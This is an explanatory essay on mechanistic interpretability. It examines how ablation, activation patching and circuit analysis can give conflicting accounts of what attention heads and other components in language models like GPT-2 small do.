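# Can circuit analysis revise the causal roles that behavioural tests assign to parts of a neural network?

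## Two ways to say what a component does

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Researchers in the field have two main ways of determining what a part does, and these sometimes give different answers. They can remove the part and measure how the network's score on a task changes, or they can use circuit analysis, which traces what the part reads, what it writes and which other parts depend on its output.

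One example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The text "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a bottle of milk to" should continue with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model gets such sentences right and tested attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero). When they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence containing unrelated names, the model favoured the right name by a larger margin. On this test the head is a defect, and the model would do better without it. Yet McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that the same head lowers the model's prediction error on ordinary web text. Whether head 10.7 counts as a defect therefore depends on what we mean by what a component does.

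A component is any part of a network that researchers can change on its own, from a single neuron to a whole block. Researchers infer its behavioural role from whether a task score falls, rises or stays the same after they remove or rescale it. They infer its circuit-level role from what it reads, what it computes and writes, and which components use the result. Most studies comparing the two kinds of role used language models with at most about nine billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to leading commercial systems, which are far larger.

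### How a transformer adds up its answer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture used by nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and one MLP block, a small network of neurons that processes each position separately.

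Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery in a form that later circuit work took over. Each component reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and after the last layer it is a plain sum:

x = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Here x₀ is the starting vector and each o is the output of one head or one MLP block. The model rescales x (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. The product contains a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

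Because x is a sum, researchers can estimate one component's share of a token's logit by taking the dot product of the component's output, o, and the token's unembedding vector, u. This method is called direct logit attribution. For the sentence about the milk, they can calculate o · (u_John − u_Mary), which is positive if the component raises the logit for "John" relative to the logit for "Mary". The shares are approximate because the rescaling step depends on the whole sum.

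Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the network's output without counting how later components respond to it. The total effect is how much the output changes when researchers alter the component and let all later components respond. An early-layer component can have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because it may influence the output only through later components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) add in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that direct logit attribution gets less reliable the further a component is from the output.

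An attention head has two parts, and one can study them separately. The query-key part determines where the head attends. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to that point and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes: it passes the stream at the attended positions through a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds the result at the current position. With A for the attention weights, the output at position i is

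h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

If A is fixed, this is a linear function of the stream, so researchers can use the trained weights to estimate what a head would write if it attended to a given token. The formula also implies that an earlier component can influence a head by changing the query or the keys, which changes where the head attends, or by changing the values, which changes the information it moves.

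### The indirect object task

The sentence about the milk is an example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Wang and colleagues generated their examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In each example, the giver's name appears twice, and the model should complete the sentence with the name that appears once. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

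A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output what is left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries this out. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. Four types of head in this one recur throughout the literature:

- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to the name that appears once and raise that name's logit.
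- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second mention of the repeated name and steer the name movers' attention away from it. The S is for subject.
- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in all, do little of the copying in the intact model and take it on when the name movers are gone.

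The remaining heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass its location to the S-inhibition heads.

The name movers illustrate the kind of evidence that supports a circuit-level role. These heads have a large positive direct effect on the logit difference, but that alone does not show that they copy names. Wang and colleagues therefore took the residual stream at a name's position, put it through a head's output-value matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and checked whether the same name had one of the five highest logits. It did in over 95% of samples for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

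### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative, and the results depend on the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant and work badly without it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the model needs to do the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

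Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. The network produces such values in normal operation, although their combination with the rest of the current input may be new.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on them and Δ the gap. Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose

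λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the distinction between the two answers and −1 swaps one answer's value for the other's. Zero ablation lands on 0 only if the midpoint happens to be zero. Resampling from a balanced pool of prompts either changes little or swaps the signal almost completely, depending on the draw. Mean ablation of two IOI name movers was neutral on average, but the dose fell outside the range between the two natural values for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and for 40% with head 9.6. One procedure, then, can be a mild intervention on one head and a violent one on its neighbour.

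The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter much less in aggregate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two on whole circuits of components and finds that the drops in accuracy correlate at 0.90 to 0.97. This suggests that both methods rank circuits similarly, but they could still give different results for a particular head on a particular sentence.

Activation patching gives more control. Researchers run the model on one input, save a component's activation, and copy it into a run on another input to see whether the output changes to match. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests which components carry the identity of the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence tests which carry the language.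 Copying activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one shows which are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows which ones the behaviour needs, and is the same operation as resampling ablation.

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything downstream, while path patching changes it along only one connection. To test the connection from head A to head B, Wang and colleagues held all other heads at their original values, gave A its value from a sentence with unrelated names, and recorded the input B would receive. In a final run, they replaced only B's input with the recorded one and let the rest of the model run normally. The experiment on head 10.7 used the same method, with the model's final output in place of B. MLP blocks were recomputed in these runs, so a "direct" path here may pass through MLPs but not through another head.

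With these tools one can also test a circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when researchers replace everything outside it. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all attention heads outside their circuit, left the MLP blocks alone, and found that the logit difference came within 0.46 of the original 3.56, or 87% of it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

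f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

in which m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it recovers nothing.

Mueller and colleagues also point out that people use the word for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help with a task, while others want all the components that explain what the model does, including those that hurt performance on it. Including head 10.7 lowers a circuit's score under the first goal, but the head belongs in the circuit under the second, so the benchmark scores the two goals separately.

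A good faithfulness score also doesn't establish each head's role. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, while the more complete circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit's weakness appeared only when they knocked out further heads from both it and the model, either at random or a whole type at a time. The model then performed much better than the simpler circuit.

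### Relevance and role

A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if altering it changes the output. Its causal role is the operation it performs for the rest of the system. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once. A permanent lesion also impairs the singing, but it then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream of the region, and part of its effect on singing came from that disturbance.

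Head ablation has the same limitation. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a head may serve several functions depending on context, in which case ablation shows that the head is important but not what it is important for. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly describes ablation as a test of components' importance and patching as a test of the causal relations between them.

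Hu and colleagues ask researchers who want to move from relevance to role to state the operation they think a component performs, then predict where its effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should not. The work on S-inhibition heads comes close to this. Path patching had shown that these heads affect the logit difference through the name movers' queries, but not whether they send the identity of the repeated name, its position in the sentence, or both. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the identity signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal cut it to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name, and reversing both cut it to −3.16. The heads therefore send both signals, and position has the larger effect, which simple ablation of the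 four heads could not have shown.

The sign of a score can also mislead. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, that lowers the logit of the name it attends to, as head 10.7 does. But this head attends to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so lowering its logit helps the model. The two heads perform much the same operation but have opposite behavioural roles.

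Reading a component's weights is not enough to establish its role either. Ahmad and colleagues searched four models of seven to nine billion parameters for neurons and similar units whose output weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". They then had the models judge factual statements. One or two units in each model accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the others, whose weights were just as easy to interpret, had no effect or pushed against the correct verdict.

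Researchers usually assign behavioural roles by ablation, but they also use ablation to test circuits, so the method alone doesn't distinguish behavioural roles from circuit-level ones. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, in which researchers typically patch components one at a time to find out which are involved, from confirmatory ones, in which they patch many at once to check a hypothesis about a circuit. Behavioural and circuit-level roles differ in how much the evidence shows beyond the change in the score.

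When circuit evidence meets a behavioural role, there are five possible outcomes:

1. The role is confirmed. Name movers raise the score on the IOI task, and the test of their weights shows the copying that would explain it.
2. The role becomes more precise. "Needed for the task" turns into "tells the name movers which position to avoid", as with the S-inhibition heads.
3. The role is reversed in sign. A component that looked harmful turns out to help the model, or one that looked helpful turns out to work against it.
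4. The role moves to another component. The ablation did change the score, but the operation in question happens elsewhere, in a component that depends on the ablated one.
5. The role is withdrawn. The score changed because of the replacement value, or because the rest of the network reacted to the damage, and the component does not do the job in the intact model.

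## What ablation and patching can establish in principle

A researcher can carry out an ablation correctly, measure the score exactly, and still infer the wrong role for the ablated component. Noise or a badly chosen replacement value can cause this error, but it can also occur without them, even in a network of three components whose workings we know completely.

### A network of three components

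Suppose that a network's score is the sum of what three components write, and that positive numbers favour the right answer:

- Head A writes 4.
- Suppressor S reads A's output and writes minus half of it.
- Backup B also reads A's output and writes half of (4 − A), so it writes more as A writes less.

Removing a component sets its output to zero, and the components that remain respond to the change.

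| Removed | A writes | S writes | B writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | – | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | −2 | – | 2 |
| S | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| A and S | – | – | 2 | 2 |

A is the only source of the right answer in the intact network, and B keeps the answer right when A fails. Judged by single ablations alone, however, A and B are irrelevant and S is harmful.

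Mean and resampling ablation would also find no effect for A, because the score, A − A/2 + (4 − A)/2, equals 2 whatever A writes. Measuring A's direct effect does reveal its role. If we hold S at −2 and B at 0 while removing A, the score falls from 2 to −2, a direct effect of 4.

We can't detect B's role from its direct effect, because B writes 0 in the intact network. Joint ablation works better. Once A is ablated, ablating B as well lowers the score from 2 to 0. This shows that B can support the answer, but not that A's output normally keeps B's output at 0. To show that, we have to test the connection from A to B. If we use path patching to change A's value from 4 to 0 only where B reads it, B's output rises from 0 to 2.

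The direct effect of S (−2) and its ablation both show that S lowers the score on this input. Varying what S reads shows that it opposes whatever A writes, so it would be a mistake to conclude that S favours the wrong answer. On an input where A wrongly writes −4, S writes 2 and B writes 4. The score is again 2, but removing S would lower it to 0. S therefore lowers the score on one input and raises it on the other by performing the same operation.

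The example also shows why a faithful circuit can be the wrong one. If we keep only B, the score is 2, as in the intact network. B is therefore the smallest circuit that reproduces the score, although it contributes nothing when the network is intact. Keeping A and S without B also gives a score of 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a model's weights into simple parts, sets a stricter requirement that every subset containing the important parts must reproduce the output. B alone fails, because running it with A but without S gives 4. A and S together pass, because adding B changes nothing. Checking every subset of a real model's parts is impossible, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that damage the output most. This requirement still applies to only one input at a time. It correctly identifies what the network uses here but leaves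 out B, the backup.

Tests that remove one part at a time have a related weakness, because they can miss groups of parts that could be removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes locally minimal circuits, which fail if any single part is removed, from subset-minimal ones, which fail if any group of parts is removed. A circuit can be the first without being the second because the effects of removals can cancel. Removing S alone changes our score from 2 to 4, but removing A and S together leaves it at 2.

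### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers faced this problem long before neural networks. Under the but-for test, the usual test for a cause, a factor is a cause if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case in which Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Neither passes the test, since Bob would have died anyway. Dyrkolbotn argues that the test is hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but that it identifies too few.

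Ablating one component is a but-for test. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two situations in which this test misses causes, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's.

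Mueller imagines a neural case of overdetermination in which two neurons feed a third whose activation levels off. Either input alone can push the third neuron close to its maximum, so removing only one barely changes its activation. For example, if the third neuron's output is the sum of its inputs, capped at 1, and each input is 1, then the output is 1 with either input or both, and 0 with neither.

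Backup B is a preempted cause, since A's activity keeps it at zero. Mueller expects single ablations to find the active cause in such cases and miss only the backup. That holds when the backup compensates only partly, which Heimersheim and Nanda report is usual in language models. In our network B compensates completely, so ablating A alone doesn't change the output, and single ablations miss A as well.

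Scores from single and joint ablations can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. In both cases, removing either component alone changes nothing and removing both destroys the behaviour. The cases differ in the intact network, where overdetermining causes are both active but a preempted cause is idle. Dyrkolbotn proposes regarding a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence of preemption. In a neural network, the connection from A to B could provide that evidence.

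Preemption is also easier to discover than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they have found and check whether new ones start to matter. With overdetermination they have no such starting point and may need to search over sets of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. He also suggests injecting high activations into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones.

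Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add their contributions together, so each leaves a measurable trace. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a possible case in a language model whose feed-forward layer (its MLP block) performs explicit logical operations. One unit responds to the distinction between function words and content words, yet ablating its output changes next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction error). The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and reports in support that ablating a whole block does more damage than the single ablations added together. It recommends removing the feature's direction from all the units that carry it at once. But the architecture is unusual, and the result doesn't establish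 how common overdetermination is in ordinary transformers.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can expose some causes that ablation misses, because it works in two directions. In noising, researchers copy activations from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on the intact prompt, and in denoising they copy them the other way.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. Suppose component C is active if A or B is active. Noising only A or only B has no effect, because the other still activates C, while denoising either one restores C. If C instead needs both A and B, noising either one deactivates C, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

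In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections by whether noising, denoising or both can find them. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both have effects that add up. The paper also shows that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to discard backups.

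Real components rarely behave like pure gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account of why the two directions disagree. Let Y be the score, c the intact prompt, r the corrupted one and M the component's activation. Then

noising effect = Y(c) − Y(c, with M from r)

denoising effect = Y(r, with M from c) − Y(r)

The difference between the two is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. It is zero if the effects of the component and of everything else are additive, and small if the two prompts are nearly alike.

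In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be almost as large as the effect. For name mover head 9.9 on the IOI task, denoising gave an effect of 2.575 and noising only 0.294. The head ranked first of 144 on one measure and twelfth on the other. These runs used corrupted prompts with unrelated names, for which the two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 across all heads. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names.

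Denoising can miss heads that noising finds, so we can't conclude that it is the better measure. Nine IOI heads detect the repeated name or help pass on that information. Noising placed all nine among the top 26, while denoising placed only one of them there. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads supplies little of the information that the rest of the mechanism needs.

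Whether a group of components helps or harms a task can also depend on the state of other components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the gap. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been ablated.

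Denoising has another limitation, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Sufficiency under patching therefore doesn't show that a component performs the whole computation, since it may only pass on the result.

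### The patching–ablation dissociation theorem

In the three-component network, ablation misleads because other components respond. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even if nothing responds. The theorem applies to an idealised network with three properties:

- Each component adds its output to a running sum, in a fixed direction and by an amount that depends on the input.
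- The network chooses between two answers by the sign of a score, which is a linear function of that sum.
- Removing or patching one component leaves all the others unchanged.

Take two inputs with opposite answers, a donor d and a receiver r. Let α(x) be the amount that a component writes on input x, and β the fixed weight that this amount has in the score. On the receiver,

patching from the donor changes the score by β(α(d) − α(r))

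ablation changes the score by −βα(r)

The effect of patching therefore depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its activation on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Khemais gives a construction in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. The smallest version has two components, both with β = 1. Each writes −0.5 on the receiver, for a score of −1, and 1 on the donor, for a score of 2. Patching either component into the receiver gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating either gives −0.5, which does not. A researcher might therefore call each component decisive after patching alone, or dispensable after ablation alone.

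Conversely, patching a component that writes 3 on both inputs changes nothing, but removing it lowers the score by 3.

This disagreement arises partly because the two interventions change the component by different amounts. In Khemais's construction, patching moves the component by 1.5 and zero ablation moves it by 0.5. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, where +1 leaves a component as it was and −1 swaps in the other answer's value, zero ablation here corresponds to +1/3, so it doesn't remove the distinction between the answers. Replacing the component with its mean over the two inputs would remove it, but the score would still be −0.25 and the decision would stand, because the other component is enough to maintain it.

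The difference comes from the value that replaces a component's original output, not from the fact that Khemais ablates components by editing the network's weights. The paper also proves that, for one component on one input, editing the weights has exactly the same result as making the corresponding change to the component's output.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the theorem. Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a list, with a marker that determined how to read the query. In one of them, patching the first layer's MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais ablated the same block, the network still correctly answered 57% of queries of the receiver's type. The two methods gave different results, but the ablation clearly did a lot of damage. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais looked for the same pattern on the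 IOI task in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It appeared in most of the five instances tested and was weak or absent in at least one.

The third assumption is also false for ordinary transformers. Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, and so usually its output. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 combinations of removed components in the small networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the idealised theory predicted the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations did not separate them in the full set.

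Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, show how much the choice of intervention can matter in a pretrained model. They compared zeroing a component's output with swapping in its output from another prompt. For each intervention, they divided the mean squared change in the score by twice the score's variance, which puts the two effects on the same scale. On factual questions, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked between 9th and 13th of 24 attention and MLP blocks on three standard measures of importance. It ranked first when measured by swapping, which had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it.

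For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small's top prediction is "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the block's output with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. They conclude that the block carries information about what the prompt is asking, and that wrong information does more harm than none. Holding the late attention and MLP blocks at their original outputs removed 82% of the effect. So a large swap effect locates information that the model uses, but the model still relies heavily on later components to turn that information into an answer.

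### What a wiring diagram leaves open

The connections in a network establish only which parts could influence which others. In GPT-2 small, every attention head can receive input from every head in an earlier layer, which makes 9,504 pairs. Each pair can be connected through the queries, the keys or the values, so a diagram of every possible influence would rule out very little.

The weights show which connections are strong, but not which are in use. In Khemais's notation, we can calculate β from the weights, but we have to run the model on an input to get α(x). Backup B has a strong connection to the score but writes nothing as long as A writes 4. If A writes 4 on every input the network encounters, B's connection never affects the answer.

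A chain of causal links from a component to the output doesn't guarantee that changing the component will change the output either. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, in the three-component network, A affects S and B, and both can affect the score, but changing A leaves the score at 2.

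Researchers may still have reason to keep some components that have no effect on the output. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The original analysis, which measured effects only on the model's answer, had found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that contribute to it. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. These explain how the model builds the feature that promotes the next item.

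Interventions on individual connections can also distinguish causal diagrams that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. Suppose changing A changes both B and the output. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes input from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching all of A gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them because changing the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

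All such measurements depend on the inputs researchers choose. If they patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", they won't find the components that establish that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing on both prompts.

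## Roles assigned by ablation, and how stable they are

Early evidence about the roles of attention heads came from pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. The model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only eight of them changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount when zeroed, and zeroing four of those eight raised it. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of those in BERT, an early language model, without noticeable loss. Performance fell sharply after that. If removing a head by itself made no difference, they called it "redundant given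 the rest of the model", which is a weaker claim than saying it does nothing.

### Causal head gating

Ablating heads one at a time assigns each head a role while all the others are intact. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead assign roles to all heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (head removed) and 1 (head intact). They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the gates to maximise the probability the model gives to a task's target text. The method needs no hypothesis about any head and no specially built pairs of prompts, so it also works on open-ended material such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

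The value of a gate fitted in this way is ambiguous. The fit opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that hurt, but nothing moves the gate of a head that makes no difference, and it may end up near 1 by accident. Nam and colleagues therefore add a second term to the quantity they minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ logit(g)

Here x is a prompt, y the target text, G the full set of gates and g a single gate. The function logit(g) = log(g / (1 − g)) grows as a gate opens, and they clip it so that the first term dominates. A positive λ favours open gates and a negative λ favours closed ones. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue twice from that common starting point, once with each sign. Call a head's gate G⁺ after the fit that favours open gates and G⁻ after the fit that favours closed ones. Its three scores are

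facilitation = G⁻

interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A facilitating head stays on even when the fit favours removal, and an interfering head stays off even when the fit favours retention. The gate of an irrelevant head goes wherever the extra term pushes it. Some invented values show how the scores separate the cases:

| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance | Label |
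|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Facilitating |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Interfering |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Irrelevant |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four models from the Llama 3 family with one to eight billion parameters, one of which was trained to follow instructions. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, questions about syntax and commonsense questions.

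To check the scores, they kept each model's G⁺ gates in place and ranked the heads by one of the scores. Going down the ranking, they compared the effect of switching heads fully off with that of switching them fully on. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it. So the labels predict the effects of ablation. But the check used the same gates that produced the labels, so it doesn't show that a head would keep its label if a different set of heads were active.

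### Ten fits, different labels

Nam and colleagues repeated every fit ten times with different random seeds, keeping the model and the task the same. Counting a score of at least 0.5 as a label, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Few had the same one of these labels in every run. The ranges below cover the four models, in per cent of heads:

| Task | Facilitating in all runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all runs | Interfering in at least one |
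|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 |

In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating on the syntax task at least once over the ten runs, and 57.2% were interfering at least once. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads had both labels. A head can have both in a single run only if its gate ends up higher when the fit favours closed gates than when it favours open ones. That should be rare, so most of these heads probably switched labels between runs.

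The proportion of heads with each label was much more stable than the labels of individual heads. On syntax and commonsense questions, 63.0% and 64.6% of heads were irrelevant, and about a quarter were facilitating. On mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating. The distribution of scores for a given task was nearly the same in all four models, despite their different sizes and training. We can therefore be fairly confident that mathematics engages more heads than syntax does, but the label of a particular head may change on a second run.

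Nam and colleagues conclude that head roles are not fixed, and that the same head may help or interfere depending on which others are active. In their account, a model contains several small sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for the task, and different runs settle on different sets. Similarly, backup B in the three-component network is irrelevant while A is on and necessary once A is off. Part of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure, if many gate settings do almost equally well and the optimiser stops at different ones. The ten runs alone can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a label from a single run describes the head's role given that run's gate settings for all the other heads.

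A comparison with activation patching supports the idea that several different sets of heads can each be sufficient. Nam and colleagues used patching in the instruction-tuned three-billion-parameter model to find heads that carry information about which task a list of examples demonstrates, and heads that apply abstract patterns such as ABA. These heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. But the comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, because a head identified by patching could look irrelevant in any single run.

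Nam and colleagues also fitted gates that preserve one version of a task and destroy another. In one version the prompt gave ten worked examples, and in the other it gave an instruction and a single example. Gates fitted on five word tasks carried over to a sixth. When the fit preserved the ten-example version, accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals fell only from 98% to 92% with ten examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. The reverse fit worked less well, since accuracy on the version it should have preserved fell from 98% to 21%. These results are more informative than a single label because they tie some heads to working out what the task is. Nam and colleagues still list as a limitation that the method finds heads that matter without explaining why they matter or what they compute. The next section describes how circuit analysis has since led to a different reading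 of one head labelled interfering.

The labels have also changed meaning between papers. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) used head gating to reduce confident errors in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Its printed rule calls a head interfering if the gate stays open when the fit favours keeping heads and closes when the fit favours removing them, which was the original method's definition of an irrelevant head. It calls a head irrelevant if the gate closes in both fits, which was the original definition of interfering. The swap doesn't affect which heads the researchers considered removing, because that depended only on whether a head was facilitating. They typically fitted the gates on fewer than 50 examples and zeroed six to eight heads. The models' confidence then matched their accuracy better on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with little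 change in accuracy. Researchers can evidently find a useful set of heads to remove without settling what each head does.

Automated searches for circuits have a similar problem, since they too select components by how much the output changes. One such search, ACDC, works backwards through a model and drops every connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer produces substantially different circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe circuits that change with a new batch of prompts from the same source, and offer a search method that reduces this variation. Better estimates won't remove all of it, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that in GPT-2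 small the importance of a connection differs from one input to the next even when computed exactly. So a circuit from a single automated search isn't necessarily better evidence of a head's role than a single ablation.

### An audit of single-head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, looked at errors that, unlike instability between runs, wouldn't show up when the experiment was repeated. The model was again GPT-2 small. In the main task, it was given four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then produce the fourth. Simple addition served as a comparison task.

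Huang found the first error in an existing piece of code. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. In GPT-2 small each of the twelve heads in a layer supplies 64 of the 768 numbers that go into this matrix. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head. The existing code instead zeroed 64 numbers after it, and so removed a slice of what all twelve heads had written together. The code ran without complaint and produced a plausible ranking of heads. But its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct ablation, and the five most important heads on one ranking included none of the five on the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no head in common. (Nam and colleagues place their gates before the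 output matrix, where they do act on single heads.)

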